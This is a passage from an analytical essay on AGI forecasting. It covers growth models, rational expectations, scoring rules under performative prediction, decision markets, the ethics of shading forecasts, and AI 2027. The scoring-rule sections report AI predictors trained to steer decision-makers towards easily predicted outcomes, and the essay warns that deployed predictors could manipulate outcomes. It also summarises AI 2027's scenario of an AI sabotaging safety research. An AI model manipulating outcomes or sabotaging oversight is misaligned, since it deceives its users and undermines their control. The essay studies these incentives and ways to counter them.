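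Events since 2023 suggest that something like an early wake-up may have happened. Davidson estimates that AI able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks would be worth about $10 trillion a year, which implies roughly $3 trillion for 6%. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at only about a thirtieth of that rate, but the investment boom had already begun. However, Davidson's 6% refers to what AI could do after some reorganisation at work, which may be much more than customers have paid for so far.

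Davidson's median date for AGI was 2043. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), computing power and algorithms both improved faster than he expected, and updating his model moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Expectations could explain part of the faster growth in computing power, but so could AI becoming useful sooner than he expected.

### GATE: a planner who looks ahead

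Epoch AI's model, *GATE* (2025), gives expectations a much larger role. It connects AI development to the whole economy. Investment funds chips and research, which allow AI to automate more tasks. Automation raises output, and part of the extra output funds more investment. Building computing capacity very quickly costs more per unit, so investors can save money by starting before they need the capacity.

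A single imaginary planner makes all the decisions, choosing investment to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. In the basic version, the planner has perfect foresight, meaning it knows exactly how much computing power each further step of automation will take. So it may invest heavily today in AI that will pay off only years later. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* reports that investment in computing power may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level at the time. The $725 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest in 2026 is less than 1% of world output.

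The gap might mean that real investors don't believe in full automation, or that they do but can't capture enough of the benefit to make investing worthwhile. It might also mean that GATE's assumptions about how easy automation will be are wrong. The model can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because its planner captures every benefit and its basic version doesn't include uncertainty.

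In an optional part of GATE, the planner is unsure which of several paths automation will follow. The paths are identical at first but level off at different points. Suppose automation might stop at 40% of tasks, stop at 70%, or continue to 100%, and the planner thinks all three are equally likely. When AI passes 40%, the planner rules out the first path, and the probability of full automation rises from one-third to one-half. When AI passes 70%, it rises to 100%. Until AI passes 40%, no result can change these probabilities, and a published forecast can't change them at any point.

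A user could still easily imitate a forecast in GATE by running the model once with a one-third initial probability of full automation and again with one-half, then comparing the dates. The difference would combine the effect of beliefs on spending with the effect of spending on the date, but the user would have to guess how far a forecast moves beliefs. The effect might also be smaller than expected, because a planner who expects to be much richer soon has less reason to save, like the bond investors in the theory of interest rates.

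Users of GATE can give the planner one other mistaken belief, an underestimate of the benefits of research. The planner then invests too little and never learns from the results. But because the model has only one decision-maker, it can't represent a chip manufacturer that is unsure whether anyone will build data centres, or an AI company that hurries because it expects a rival to hurry. *GATE* lists the absence of competition and strategic behaviour among its main limitations.

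### The AI Futures Model: spending from outside

The AI Futures Model concentrates on research inside a leading AI company. It has 33 parameters by METR's count, and describes progress in three stages:

1. AI takes over coding. The model extrapolates METR's time horizons, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that AI can complete with a given reliability. It adjusts the trend for changes in computing power and staff, and for AI's own help with research.
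2. AI improves its "research taste", meaning its skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, until it matches the best human researcher. This is the Superhuman AI Researcher.
3. AI improves itself without human researchers, until progress slows near the limits of intelligence.

Whether the third stage becomes an explosion depends on whether AI's taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. In the model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling of AI's boost to research took about 0.7 times as long as the previous one, much as in the simple example with *φ* at 0.5. In the median case of the 2025 model, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if only taste improved. This is roughly equivalent to a *φ* of –0.26, and there is no explosion without more computing power or better coding. But in 38% of simulations, each doubling was still faster than the last.

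The model takes as given how much computing power the company has each year and how many people it employs. It also divides the computing power between training, experiments and automated coding in fixed shares. A real company that expected AGI next year might move nearly all of its chips from serving customers to research, but the company in the model has no expectations, so a forecast of AGI can't change its resources or how it uses them.

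These outside assumptions noticeably affect the forecast. With median parameters, the 2025 model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than its predecessor. The AI Futures Project attributes about one year of the change to slower projected growth in computing power and staff, and another two years to a lower estimate of how much AI would help before it could do all the coding.

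METR's simplified model has only eight parameters and also takes staff and computing power as given. Its median date for automating 99% of AI research is in 2032. METR notes that, unlike GATE, neither model includes the flow of money from the wider economy back into AI.

| Model | What determines investment | Whose expectations it includes | Published forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Growth rates that rise when AI can automate 6% of tasks | None explicitly | No |
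| GATE | A planner's choices | The planner's | No |
| AI Futures Model | Figures set outside the model | None | No |
| METR's simplified model | Figures set outside the model | None | No |

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses OpenAI's forecasts of its own computing power to estimate how much a compute slowdown would delay progress. If OpenAI plans its spending partly around when it expects AGI, these forecasts already reflect that belief, even though no equation includes it.

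### When everyone already expects the right date

In 1961 the economist John Muth, a colleague of Simon and Modigliani, proposed that modellers could include people's expectations without measuring them, by assuming that these expectations agree on average with the model's own predictions, given the information people have. Economists call this assumption rational expectations. People can still be wrong, but not in a way they could have predicted. For example, a farmer with rational expectations doesn't plant too much wheat every time the price has been high.

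This is almost the same idea as a self-consistent forecast, except that people work it out for themselves. In the earlier example, AGI arrived in 6 + 0.5*F* years, where *F* was the number of years people expected. With rational expectations, they would already expect 12 years, and publishing a forecast of 12 would change nothing. The forecaster influenced the date in that example only because people had wrongly expected 20.

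A model can include expectations and still give forecasts no role. Under rational expectations, a forecast matters only if it gives people information they didn't have. METR learned things inside Anthropic that investors couldn't have known, so its report could change what rational investors believed. But an AGI date that another forecaster calculated from METR's published findings would add nothing, because investors would already have made the calculation.

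People don't always use the information available to them. Italian managers changed their business decisions after a survey told them an inflation rate that they could have looked up for free. Large AI investors have more reason than most managers to seek out information, but they can't learn from past errors about the date of AGI the way farmers learn from past prices. Perfect foresight, which the basic version of GATE assumes, requires even more of investors because nothing can surprise them.

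### The Lucas critique

In 1976 Robert Lucas, who did much to spread the idea of rational expectations, used it to criticise how economists advised governments. Economists fitted equations to past data and then used them to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that the patterns in the data depended on what people had expected at the time, so a new policy that changed people's expectations could change the patterns too.

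The standard example is inflation and unemployment. Up to the 1960s, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, which seemed to mean that governments could reduce unemployment by accepting a little more inflation. But workers and companies came to expect the inflation and built it into wages and prices. In the 1970s many countries had high inflation and high unemployment at once.

The same objection applies to forecasts of AI investment. Davidson based his growth rates after the wake-up partly on the expansion of wartime weapons production, and on American defence and space research after the Second World War. Weapons manufacturers expanded because they expected governments to keep buying, but investors in data centres have no such guarantee and might spend less if they expected a government to restrict AI.

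A model with a fixed investment path can give the wrong answer about the effects of a planned pause. Suppose Congress announced in 2027 that it would ban very large training runs from 2029. Companies might rush to finish their runs before the ban, so AGI could arrive sooner than if Congress had said nothing. Or they might cancel data centres that wouldn't be ready until 2030, which would slow progress before the law took effect. A model that only removes some computing power from 2029 onwards would leave out both reactions.

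Lucas's remedy was to model the things that policy doesn't change, such as people's goals and the available technology, and derive their decisions from these. GATE does this, and its users can test a cap on training runs or a tax on chips. GATE's planner will anticipate the policy and adjust. But a planner who cares about everyone's consumption may react quite differently from a company that fears losing to a rival.

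Some fitted relationships remain useful despite Lucas's critique. A scaling law, for example, holds whatever investors believe. Even a fitted investment trend can work well for a year or two if expectations don't change much. The critique is most serious when someone uses the trend to predict the effect of an event that would change expectations, as a widely believed forecast of imminent AGI might.

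### When one investment makes another worthwhile

Rational expectations don't always lead to a single result. A chip factory is worth building if companies will build data centres, and a data centre is worth building if there will be chips and electricity for it. When investments support one another like this, correct expectations about what others will do can lead to either high or low investment.

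Suppose many suppliers are each deciding whether to build something that AI companies need. A supplier loses $30 million if it builds and nobody else does, and makes $50 million if everyone builds. If profit rises in a straight line with the share *x* of suppliers who build, then in millions of dollars

*profit = –30 + 80x*

A supplier that builds breaks even when 37.5% of suppliers build. If suppliers all expect a smaller share to build, none do, and if they all expect a larger share, they all build. Both outcomes are stable, and in both everyone's expectations turn out to be correct.

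The effect of a forecast now depends on what people expected before it. Suppose each supplier expects some share of the others to build, and a forecast of AGI raises that expected share by 15 percentage points. If they had expected 30%, they now expect 45%, and the whole industry goes ahead. If they had expected 5% or 80%, the same forecast changes nothing. A researcher who studied only those last two cases would wrongly conclude that forecasts have no effect.

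In practice, the change would rarely be this abrupt. Suppliers differ in their costs and in what they know, and some would build for today's customers regardless of what happened with AGI. Some investments also discourage others, because each new data centre adds competition and lowers the price the next one can charge. The risk of the whole industry stalling was much greater in 2010, when AI products brought in far less money, than in 2026.

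A published forecast can have extra influence even if there is only one stable outcome. The economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin showed this in 2002, in a model where people want to be right but also want to act like everyone else. Each person has some private information and also sees a public announcement. If both are equally reliable, the weight that a person gives the announcement is

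*w = 1 / (2 − r)*

where *r* is the importance of matching other people, from 0 to just under 1. Someone who cares only about being right gives the announcement a weight of one-half. If *r* is 0.5, the weight rises to two-thirds, and if *r* is 0.8, it rises to five-sixths. People rely on the announcement more than its accuracy deserves because they know that others have seen it too.

Unlike the AI growth models, this model can include a published forecast. It also gives a reason why *AI 2027* could influence an investor who privately doubts it. But applying the formula to AI would require a value for *r*, and nobody has measured how much investors in chips and data centres care about matching each other.

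### Would a forecast variable improve the models?

A modeller could add forecasts to a growth model with a single number, *c*, the percentage by which spending rises for each year that forecasters bring their dates forward. In the example where all the links were strong, *c* was 5%, so bringing a forecast forward by five years raised spending by 25%. Where readers had already made up their minds, *c* was 0.2%, and the same five-year change raised spending by 1%.

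If AGI is ten years away and research inputs would otherwise stay constant, 25% more research brings it forward by two years. If AGI requires a fixed amount of training compute and compute grows fivefold a year, 1% more compute brings it forward by about two days. A reasonable person might make either set of assumptions, so the effect of extra research or compute on AGI's arrival date is too uncertain to show whether forecasts matter.

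Including expectations would hardly improve the predicted date, since the models have much larger uncertainties. METR notes that changing one parameter of the AI Futures Model, which controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that matched the acceleration they inferred from METR's report on Anthropic. In those simulations, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Less than three months earlier, the same model had implied that such an acceleration was very unlikely.

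Suppose a model's typical error is five years, and ignoring forecasts adds an independent error that is typically one year. Together they give a typical error of √(5² + 1²), or about 5.1 years. Removing the smaller error would reduce the total by about 2%. A modeller would do better to study how quickly AI is taking over research.

Adding a forecast variable could make a model worse. Modellers often estimate future computing power from orders and announced plans. If companies made those plans partly because of earlier forecasts, the figures already include the forecasts' effect, and a separate variable would count it twice. To avoid this, a modeller would need to estimate what companies would have planned without the forecasts, which nobody can observe.

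The variable is more useful to someone deciding whether to publish an alarming forecast, who wants to know what difference it will make. In a model that leaves forecasts out, publishing one has no effect. Running a model that includes *c* with several values would at least show which assumptions make the decision important.

Anyone adding expectations to a growth model should probably add the chance of a pause before adding extra investment. If AGI is a year away and a forecast raises the chance of a one-year industry-wide pause by 10 percentage points, it delays AGI by up to five weeks on average. If the same forecast raises training compute by 10%, it brings AGI forward by about three weeks under the fixed threshold. None of the four growth models would show either effect unless the user added it by hand.

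## Can a forecaster be rewarded for accuracy when the forecast changes the outcome?

Forecasting websites and tournaments score probability forecasts once the outcome is known. The usual scoring methods reward honesty, but only if the forecast has no effect on what happens. A forecaster whose forecast affects the outcome can sometimes get a better score by publishing a number they know is wrong.

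### The Brier score

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to grade weather forecasts that give probabilities. Let *p* be the published probability of rain, and let *y* be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster's penalty is

*(p − y)²*

Lower is better. Someone who says 70% gets a penalty of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. If the forecaster believes that the chance of rain is *q*, the penalty they expect on average is

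*q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²*

On the right-hand side, *q(1 − q)* measures how unpredictable the weather is. It is highest, at 0.25, when the chance of rain is 50%, and falls to zero when the outcome is certain. *(p − q)²* measures how far the forecast is from the forecaster's belief. A forecaster can't change the weather, so the expected penalty is lowest when they publish *p = q*. Someone who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.25 for saying 90%, and 0.30 for saying 100%.

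A scoring rule is proper if nobody can expect a better score by publishing something other than their true belief. It is strictly proper if every other forecast gives a worse expected score. Brier's score is strictly proper, but it would not be without the square in its formula. If the penalty were just the distance between *p* and *y*, someone who believed 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% but only 0.30 for saying 100%. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, is also strictly proper.

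Most research on scoring rules assumes that forecasts don't affect events. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, listed this assumption in a 1956 paper.

### When the wrong forecast scores better

Suppose an AI investment fund will open only if enough people join, and people are more likely to join if they expect it to succeed. Suppose also that when a forecaster publishes a probability *p* of success, the true probability becomes *0.2 + 0.6p*.

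| Published forecast | True probability | Unpredictability | Squared error | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The self-consistent forecast, here 50%, scores worst, as in Perdomo's example of a strong reaction. Forecasts of 0% and 100% are each wrong by 20 percentage points, but they also make the outcome more predictable, which improves the score by more than the squared error worsens it. The Brier score therefore rewards the forecaster for making the world more predictable, whether or not that benefits anyone else.

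The same incentive can lead a forecaster to understate a danger. Suppose companies take more care when the forecast probability of a serious AI accident is higher, so that publishing *p* makes the accident's probability *1 − 0.25p*. The self-consistent forecast is 80%, with an expected penalty of 0.16. If the forecaster publishes 75% instead, companies take less care and the accident's probability rises to 81%, which lowers the expected penalty to 0.156.

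### How wrong the best-scoring forecast can be

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that, for any smooth, strictly proper scoring rule, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent under fairly mild assumptions about how people might react. The exceptions include forecasts of complete certainty.

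A small shift away from the self-consistent forecast shows why. Suppose that forecast is 20%, and each percentage point added to the published forecast raises the true probability by 0.1 points, a slope of 0.1. Lowering the forecast by one point adds about 0.0001 to the squared error, but it also makes the event less likely, which reduces unpredictability by about 0.0006. For small shifts, the gain in predictability outweighs the added error because the gain is proportional to the shift, while the error penalty is proportional to its square.

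Oesterheld and colleagues also calculated that, for a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast differs from the true probability by at most half the slope. A slope of 0.1 allows an error of up to 5 percentage points, and a slope of 0.5 allows up to 25. In their simulations, the largest error reached this limit for slopes up to 0.5. With steeper slopes the largest error shrinks, because the true probability follows the forecast so closely that even an extreme forecast is nearly accurate. Under the logarithmic score, the limit is about 0.22 times the slope.

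They then simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes and 1,000 randomly generated reactions, and 948 of the runs finished. The average error, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared errors, was 0.10. Overstating one outcome's probability by seven percentage points and understating another's by seven gives an error of about that size. The reactions were often strong, so the simulation shows only that large errors are possible, not that real forecasters make them.

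### What a better scoring rule can repair

For a yes-or-no question, a scorer who knows the maximum slope can make the error as small as they like. Oesterheld and colleagues do this with exponential scoring rules. One rule of this type, where a higher score is better, is

*score = e^(60p) × (1 + 60(y − p))*

This rule is strictly proper when the forecast has no effect. In the investment fund example, the best-scoring forecast becomes 52.5%, which makes the true probability 51.5%, so the error is one percentage point instead of 20.

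But the penalties under this rule are very uneven. A small mistake that would lose a human expert $1 when the true probability is one-half would lose them about $22,000 when it is two-thirds. An AI system trained with the rule might learn to predict well near 67% and badly near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule with a similarly strong guarantee has this defect. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) had already presented a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate, but only in a particular model of yes-or-no forecasts with audits.

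With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small if the scorer knows only the maximum slope. When forecasts have little influence, the smallest error any rule can guarantee shrinks roughly in proportion to the slope. This limit applies to AGI timelines because they are probability distributions over many years. Splitting a timeline into yes-or-no questions about 2028, 2029 and 2030 wouldn't help, since each answer could affect the outcomes of all three.

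Having many forecasters helps more. Oesterheld and colleagues analyse a simple prediction market in which the public forecast is a weighted average of the traders' forecasts. If 100 traders have equal weight, each has only a hundredth of the market's influence. In the fund example, each trader's best-scoring forecast would then be within 0.3 points of the true probability, and the market's forecast would be 50%. This result depends on no trader having a large share of the market. A trader who supplied half the money could still gain by pushing the market's forecast, making it less accurate.

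### Forecasts that decide a policy

The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which people forecast what would happen under each possible policy and a decision-maker then chooses the policy with the best predicted outcome. If the choice of policy is the only way the forecasts can change the outcome, a forecast for a given policy can be correct without accounting for its own influence. But forecasters may want to influence which policy is chosen.

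Suppose a government wants to stop thieves from stealing AI models, and an expert knows that programme A has a 50% chance of working and programme B has a 25% chance. If the expert reports both chances honestly, the government chooses A, and the expert's expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If the expert is honest about B but says that A has a 20% chance, the government chooses B, and the expected penalty falls to 0.19. Lying about A improves the expert's expected score but halves the chance that the chosen programme works.

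Nobody can expose the false forecast, because the government never carries out programme A. The probabilities come from a 2010 paper by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, who used the logarithmic score. They proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can reliably prevent such false forecasts when there is one expert and the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best. The decision-maker could instead pay the expert according to how good the result is, but would then have to put a value on every possible result.

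Experts can also gain by steering the decision towards an option they know more about. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager choosing between two developers. The market gives A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and B an 80% chance. An expert who believes the right figures are 70% and 80% can earn money only by correcting the forecast for A, and only if the manager hires A. The expert can push the forecast for B below 70%, which gets A the job even though B is better. According to *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, this kind of interference ends up costing the expert nothing, because the market cancels all trades on the option that wasn't chosen.

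Chen and colleagues solve the problem by giving every option some chance of being chosen. The decision-maker then divides the expert's score by the probability of the option that came up. Suppose the government chooses the better-looking security programme 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. If the unlikely programme comes up, the expert's penalty counts 20 times as much. On average, both forecasts count equally:

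*0.95 × (penalty for A / 0.95) + 0.05 × (penalty for B / 0.05) = penalty for A + penalty for B*

The expert now expects a total penalty of 0.44 for honesty and 0.53 for claiming that A has a 20% chance, so lying to change the government's choice no longer helps. Chen and colleagues proved that strict honesty in these markets requires every option to have some chance of being chosen. Their guarantee assumes that experts care only about their average score, and it applies to one forecast at a time, so it doesn't prevent someone from misleading other traders to profit from their mistakes later.

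The remedy requires the government to choose what looks like the worse programme one time in 20. Reducing this to one time in 1,000 means multiplying some scores by 1,000, so the organiser could face enormous payouts. If the worse option is a policy that might cause a catastrophe, a government probably shouldn't promise to try it even rarely, and experts might not believe the promise. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests scoring forecasts of an observable proxy for each option's consequences. For the security programmes, the proxy could be the result of a small trial of each. Experts would then be rewarded for predicting the trials, which might be a poor guide to the full programmes.

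In an experiment by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), managers made too little use of market information when manipulators were present. Suspicion of manipulation led to worse decisions even when nobody was manipulating the market.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) avoids random choices by using at least two forecasters. Each forecaster's score is their own result minus the average of the others' results. Making the world more predictable improves everyone's result, so it gives nobody an advantage.

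Hudson's theorems concern forecasts for competing policies, but the investment fund is a simpler example of the idea. Suppose the public sees the average of two forecasts.

- If both forecasters publish 50%, each has an expected penalty of 0.25 and they tie.
- If both publish 100%, each has an expected penalty of 0.20 and they also tie.
- If one publishes 100% and the other 50%, the average is 75% and the true probability is 65%. The expected penalties are 0.35 and 0.25, so the honest forecaster wins.

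In this example, 50% is the best choice whatever the other forecaster does. Two forecasters who cared only about their own penalties would both do better by exaggerating, but exaggerating doesn't help if they care only about beating each other.

Hudson proves that when the forecasts are for different policies, competition between forecasters leads the decision-maker to the best policy. In one version, the decision-maker judges each policy by the most favourable forecast anyone gives it. If a forecaster oversells a bad policy, a rival can easily beat them by forecasting it honestly, because the honest forecast won't change the choice. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes, policies and forecasters alike, only this kind of competition can guarantee the best choice.

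The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, that none of them can gain by changing strategy alone, and that the decision-maker chooses by an announced rule and sticks to it. Forecasters have no reason to lie about rejected policies, but only a weak reason to be accurate about them.

AGI forecasters disagree about the true probabilities. Suppose two of them agree about what would happen during a pause in AI development but disagree about what would happen without one. Each expects to beat the other only if there is no pause, so each has a reason to make a pause look bad, which is the same problem as in the hiring manager example. Hudson leaves the case of forecasters with different information to future work.

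Hudson tested the method on small AI models that had to predict the results of eight possible actions. Models trained in the ordinary way learned to steer the decision-maker towards outcomes that were easy to predict. They became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate across all eight, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. Competition prevented this steering and also reduced it in models that had already learned it. The results held when random changes made the competing forecasts differ. This is mildly encouraging for cases where forecasters disagree, but the test environment was far simpler than a debate about AI policy.

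### Do these incentives matter for AGI?

For most AGI forecasters, the reward for manipulating the outcome is probably tiny. Suppose the self-consistent probability of AGI before 2029 is 20%, and raising a published forecast by one percentage point raises the true probability by only 0.02 points. The best-scoring forecast is then 19.4%, and publishing it instead of 20% lowers the expected penalty of 0.16 by about 0.00004. Nobody can estimate the chance of AGI precisely enough to exploit that difference. However, the actual effect of forecasts on the probability hasn't been measured, and it could be larger for a chief executive or for a forecaster whom governments trust.

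Reputation causes a bigger problem, even for a forecaster with no influence. Most people who publish AGI forecasts earn attention, jobs or donations rather than a payment based on a Brier score. If the public celebrates people who gave an event more than even odds when it happens, and quickly forgets them when it doesn't, someone who thinks the event has a 20% chance has a reason to publish 60%. Metaculus reduces this incentive by scoring every forecast, including those the public would forget. It also gives forecasters a peer score, which compares them with others on the same question, much as Hudson's method does.

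The score on a single AGI question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. If the true chance is 50%, a forecaster who says 20% will half the time score better than one who correctly says 50%. Practising on smaller events gives many more scores, but being good at those may not make someone good at predicting AGI.

The reward may also come too late. Suppose a forecaster expects money or reputation to be worth only a fifth as much after AGI, because the world will have changed so much. An error then matters a fifth as much if AGI arrives. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes 50% would do best to publish

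*(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%*

If the question is whether AI will kill everyone, forecasters can collect a reward only if it doesn't, so they maximize their expected reward by forecasting a probability of zero. Paying forecasters in advance can help. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 2030. But this works only if the person who pays first trusts the other to pay later.

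Decision markets are badly suited to choosing whether to pause AI development. Governments might make that choice only once, they shouldn't make it at random, and the results could take years to judge. The method would work better for a funder choosing among 100 small research projects on AI safety. The funder could pick a few of the less promising ones at random, score the forecasts within a year or two, and lose little if those projects failed.

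Oesterheld and colleagues, like Hudson, were mainly worried about AI systems that make predictions. A person may never notice that a false forecast would slightly improve their score, but training can find and reinforce even a small advantage. An AI system that millions of people consulted could have much more influence than any human forecaster. Training only on past events removes the direct reward for manipulation, since no forecast can change those events. Hudson warns that such a system might still start steering outcomes once people used it where it knew its predictions had an effect.

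## What should an honest forecaster publish?

Sometimes a forecaster could publish either of two dates and be right. In the earlier example of an investment boom, either a forecast of 8 years or one of 25 would come true if published, so evidence about chips and algorithms can't settle which to publish. Suppose the forecaster thinks people need 25 years to learn to build AGI safely. Is it dishonest to publish 25 for that reason?

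The philosopher David Velleman described this kind of freedom in his 1989 paper "Epistemic Freedom". He argues that an intention is a belief that makes itself true. Someone who decides to go for a walk believes they will go, and goes because they believe it. They could have decided to stay at home and been right about that instead. Holton, in *Free Will XV*, explains that people in this position can affirm either of two contradictory statements and be right. *Self-Fulfilling Beliefs and Doxastic Voluntarism in contemporary epistemology* gives the example of a person who will become a millionaire just by believing it. On Velleman's view, this person has an "epistemic license" to believe it, and wanting the money is a good enough reason.

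In *Rational Feedback*, Reaber imagines a woman who can read your mind and will snap her fingers if and only if you believe she will. Whether you believe she will or believe she won't, you will be right, so reasoning about what is true seems to leave you free to believe either. Matthew Kopec argued in 2015 that self-fulfilling cases refute the Uniqueness Thesis, which holds that a body of evidence supports only one rational response.

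Hilary Greaves considered similar cases with probabilities in "Epistemic Decision Theory" (2013). Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of succeeding equals his confidence, so any level of confidence would be correct. Alice wants a promotion, but her insecure boss prefers people who doubt themselves. If her confidence is *x*, her chance of promotion is *1 − x*, so only 50% would be correct.

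In Greaves's hardest case, Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If she is certain that the first child is there, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out. If she is certain that the child isn't there, all ten will come out. Under the Brier score, being certain that the child is there gives Emily an expected penalty of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 points. Being certain that the child isn't there gives her a penalty of only 1 point, because she can then predict the other ten perfectly. Most people would still call it irrational to deny that the child is there. Greaves found no decision theory based on accuracy that gave the intuitive answer in every case. *Counterfactualism Handout* reports that philosophers call such trades "epistemic bribes".

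An AGI forecaster could also have an incentive to lie. Suppose exaggerating what today's models can do would attract investment and make next year's progress easier to predict. The exaggeration would be dishonest even if it improved the forecaster's average score.

Publishing a forecast of 25 years isn't a lie of that kind, because the forecast would come true. But some philosophers object to Velleman that wanting to end up with a true belief differs from wanting to believe what is true. Before choosing, the forecaster has no more reason to expect AGI in 25 years than in 8. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* instead attributes our apparent freedom to ignorance, since people who are still deliberating don't know what they will decide. A colleague who knows that this forecaster always chooses the safer option could predict AGI in 25 years from the evidence alone.

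A forecaster also has to think about what readers will infer. *Counterfactualism Handout* mentions a view from Barnett (2023) that you may assert anything that would probably be true if you asserted it. That view would permit publishing either 8 or 25 years. But most readers of "25 years" would wrongly conclude that the forecaster thinks AGI is hard to build.

The forecaster can avoid misleading investors by explaining that either date would come true if investors expected it, and recommending the later one. If investors still wait because each expects the others to wait, the forecaster has helped them coordinate without deceiving anyone. If the forecast works only when investors don't know about the other date, the forecaster is manipulating them.

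Forecasters may not have a choice between self-consistent dates for AGI, because nobody has shown that people react to forecasts strongly enough for either of two different dates to come true if published. If only one date would come true, publishing a different one because it would be better for the world means publishing a false forecast.

### Ignoring, correcting, shading or hiding

The easiest option is for forecasters to ignore their own influence, which is reasonable for most of them because the error is probably small. A chief executive or a government's main adviser has less excuse, because their audience can act on the forecast immediately.

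If a forecaster publishes only a self-consistent date, readers can't tell how much of it comes from evidence about AI and how much from a guess about how they will react to the forecast. The forecaster could solve this by giving one number without that guess and one with it, for example "16 years if nobody changes their plans because of this forecast, and 15 after allowing for the investment I expect it to attract".

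Shading a forecast means publishing a date the forecaster doesn't believe, to influence what people do. Suppose a forecaster expects AGI in 2033 but publishes 2029 to make officials act sooner. Investors will read the forecast too, and might speed AI up by more than the officials slow it down. The false date could also mislead a student choosing a degree, whom the forecaster never meant to influence. If shading becomes common, readers will start to correct for it. Once they routinely add four years to alarming forecasts, they will read an honest forecast of 2029 as 2033.

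An accurate warning can also have bad effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* describes a weatherman who warns that a midnight tsunami will kill people along the shore. The warning draws sightseers who come to watch the wave, and some of them drown, which makes the prediction true.

Someone who fears such effects might share a forecast only with selected people. In "Information Hazards" (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. One of his categories is the attention hazard, where pointing out facts that are already public can be dangerous because it shows people what is worth pursuing. Most AGI forecasts would fall into this category, since they draw conclusions from public evidence.

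In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, an interview with the writer Jasmine Sun on jasmi.news, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says that he wrote a non-public scenario while working at OpenAI. Writing it made him realise that companies a few months behind the leader would have an interest in raising concerns about safety. That insight would have been useful to legislators, but they couldn't read the scenario.

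Outsiders also can't check private forecasts, and the executives and investors most likely to receive them are well placed to use them for competitive advantage. Secrecy may not achieve much, since Kokotajlo says that many people at AI companies already expected something like *AI 2027*. Bostrom's concern applies better to a training method that a rival could copy than to a date, so a forecaster can withhold the method and still publish the date.

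### AI 2027 and its two endings

*AI 2027* is an example of a forecast published as a detailed story instead of a number. In the story, employees of a fictional company, OpenBrain, find signs that its AI is sabotaging safety research. Someone leaks a memo about this to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, they keep racing, and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, they slow down by a few months, switch to a safer way of building AI, and keep control of it.

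The foreword to *AI 2027* says that its goal is predictive accuracy and that it is not "a recommendation or exhortation". In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland add that some people mix prediction with recommendation to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. They say they are "emphatically" not doing this, because they hope the events in the story don't happen.

In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland gives several reasons for the second ending. The team wanted to show what success might look like and which decisions could lead to it. They also worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were. They tried to write a version in which people had enough time to solve the safety problems properly, but couldn't find one in which governments behaved realistically, so the hopeful ending depends on luck.

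When a forecast has two endings, readers may assume they are about equally likely. MIRI, a research institute that considers superhuman AI extremely dangerous, published a review called *Thoughts on AI 2027*. The reviewer calls the race ending the only realistic one and the slowdown "an exercise in hope". A probability beside each ending would have shown readers how likely the forecasters thought it was.

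A detailed scenario also has to include unlikely events. Lifland gives the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A writer who always chooses the most likely development will never include it. But over two years the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%, so a story without any would be too calm. If the writer puts one in a particular month, that detail will almost certainly be wrong. Lifland thinks the team may have included too few unlikely events.

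Kokotajlo says the chance of events following the scenario exactly is extremely small. He hoped other people would write alternative branches, so that readers could see many possibilities instead of one. A contest for alternative scenarios drew only about 15 entries, most of which he considered poor. The Centre for Future Generations has published scenarios with several endings each, "rather than predicting a single outcome". That avoids false certainty, but a set of endings without probabilities can't turn out to be wrong, so readers can't use it to judge the forecasters later.

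### The year in the title

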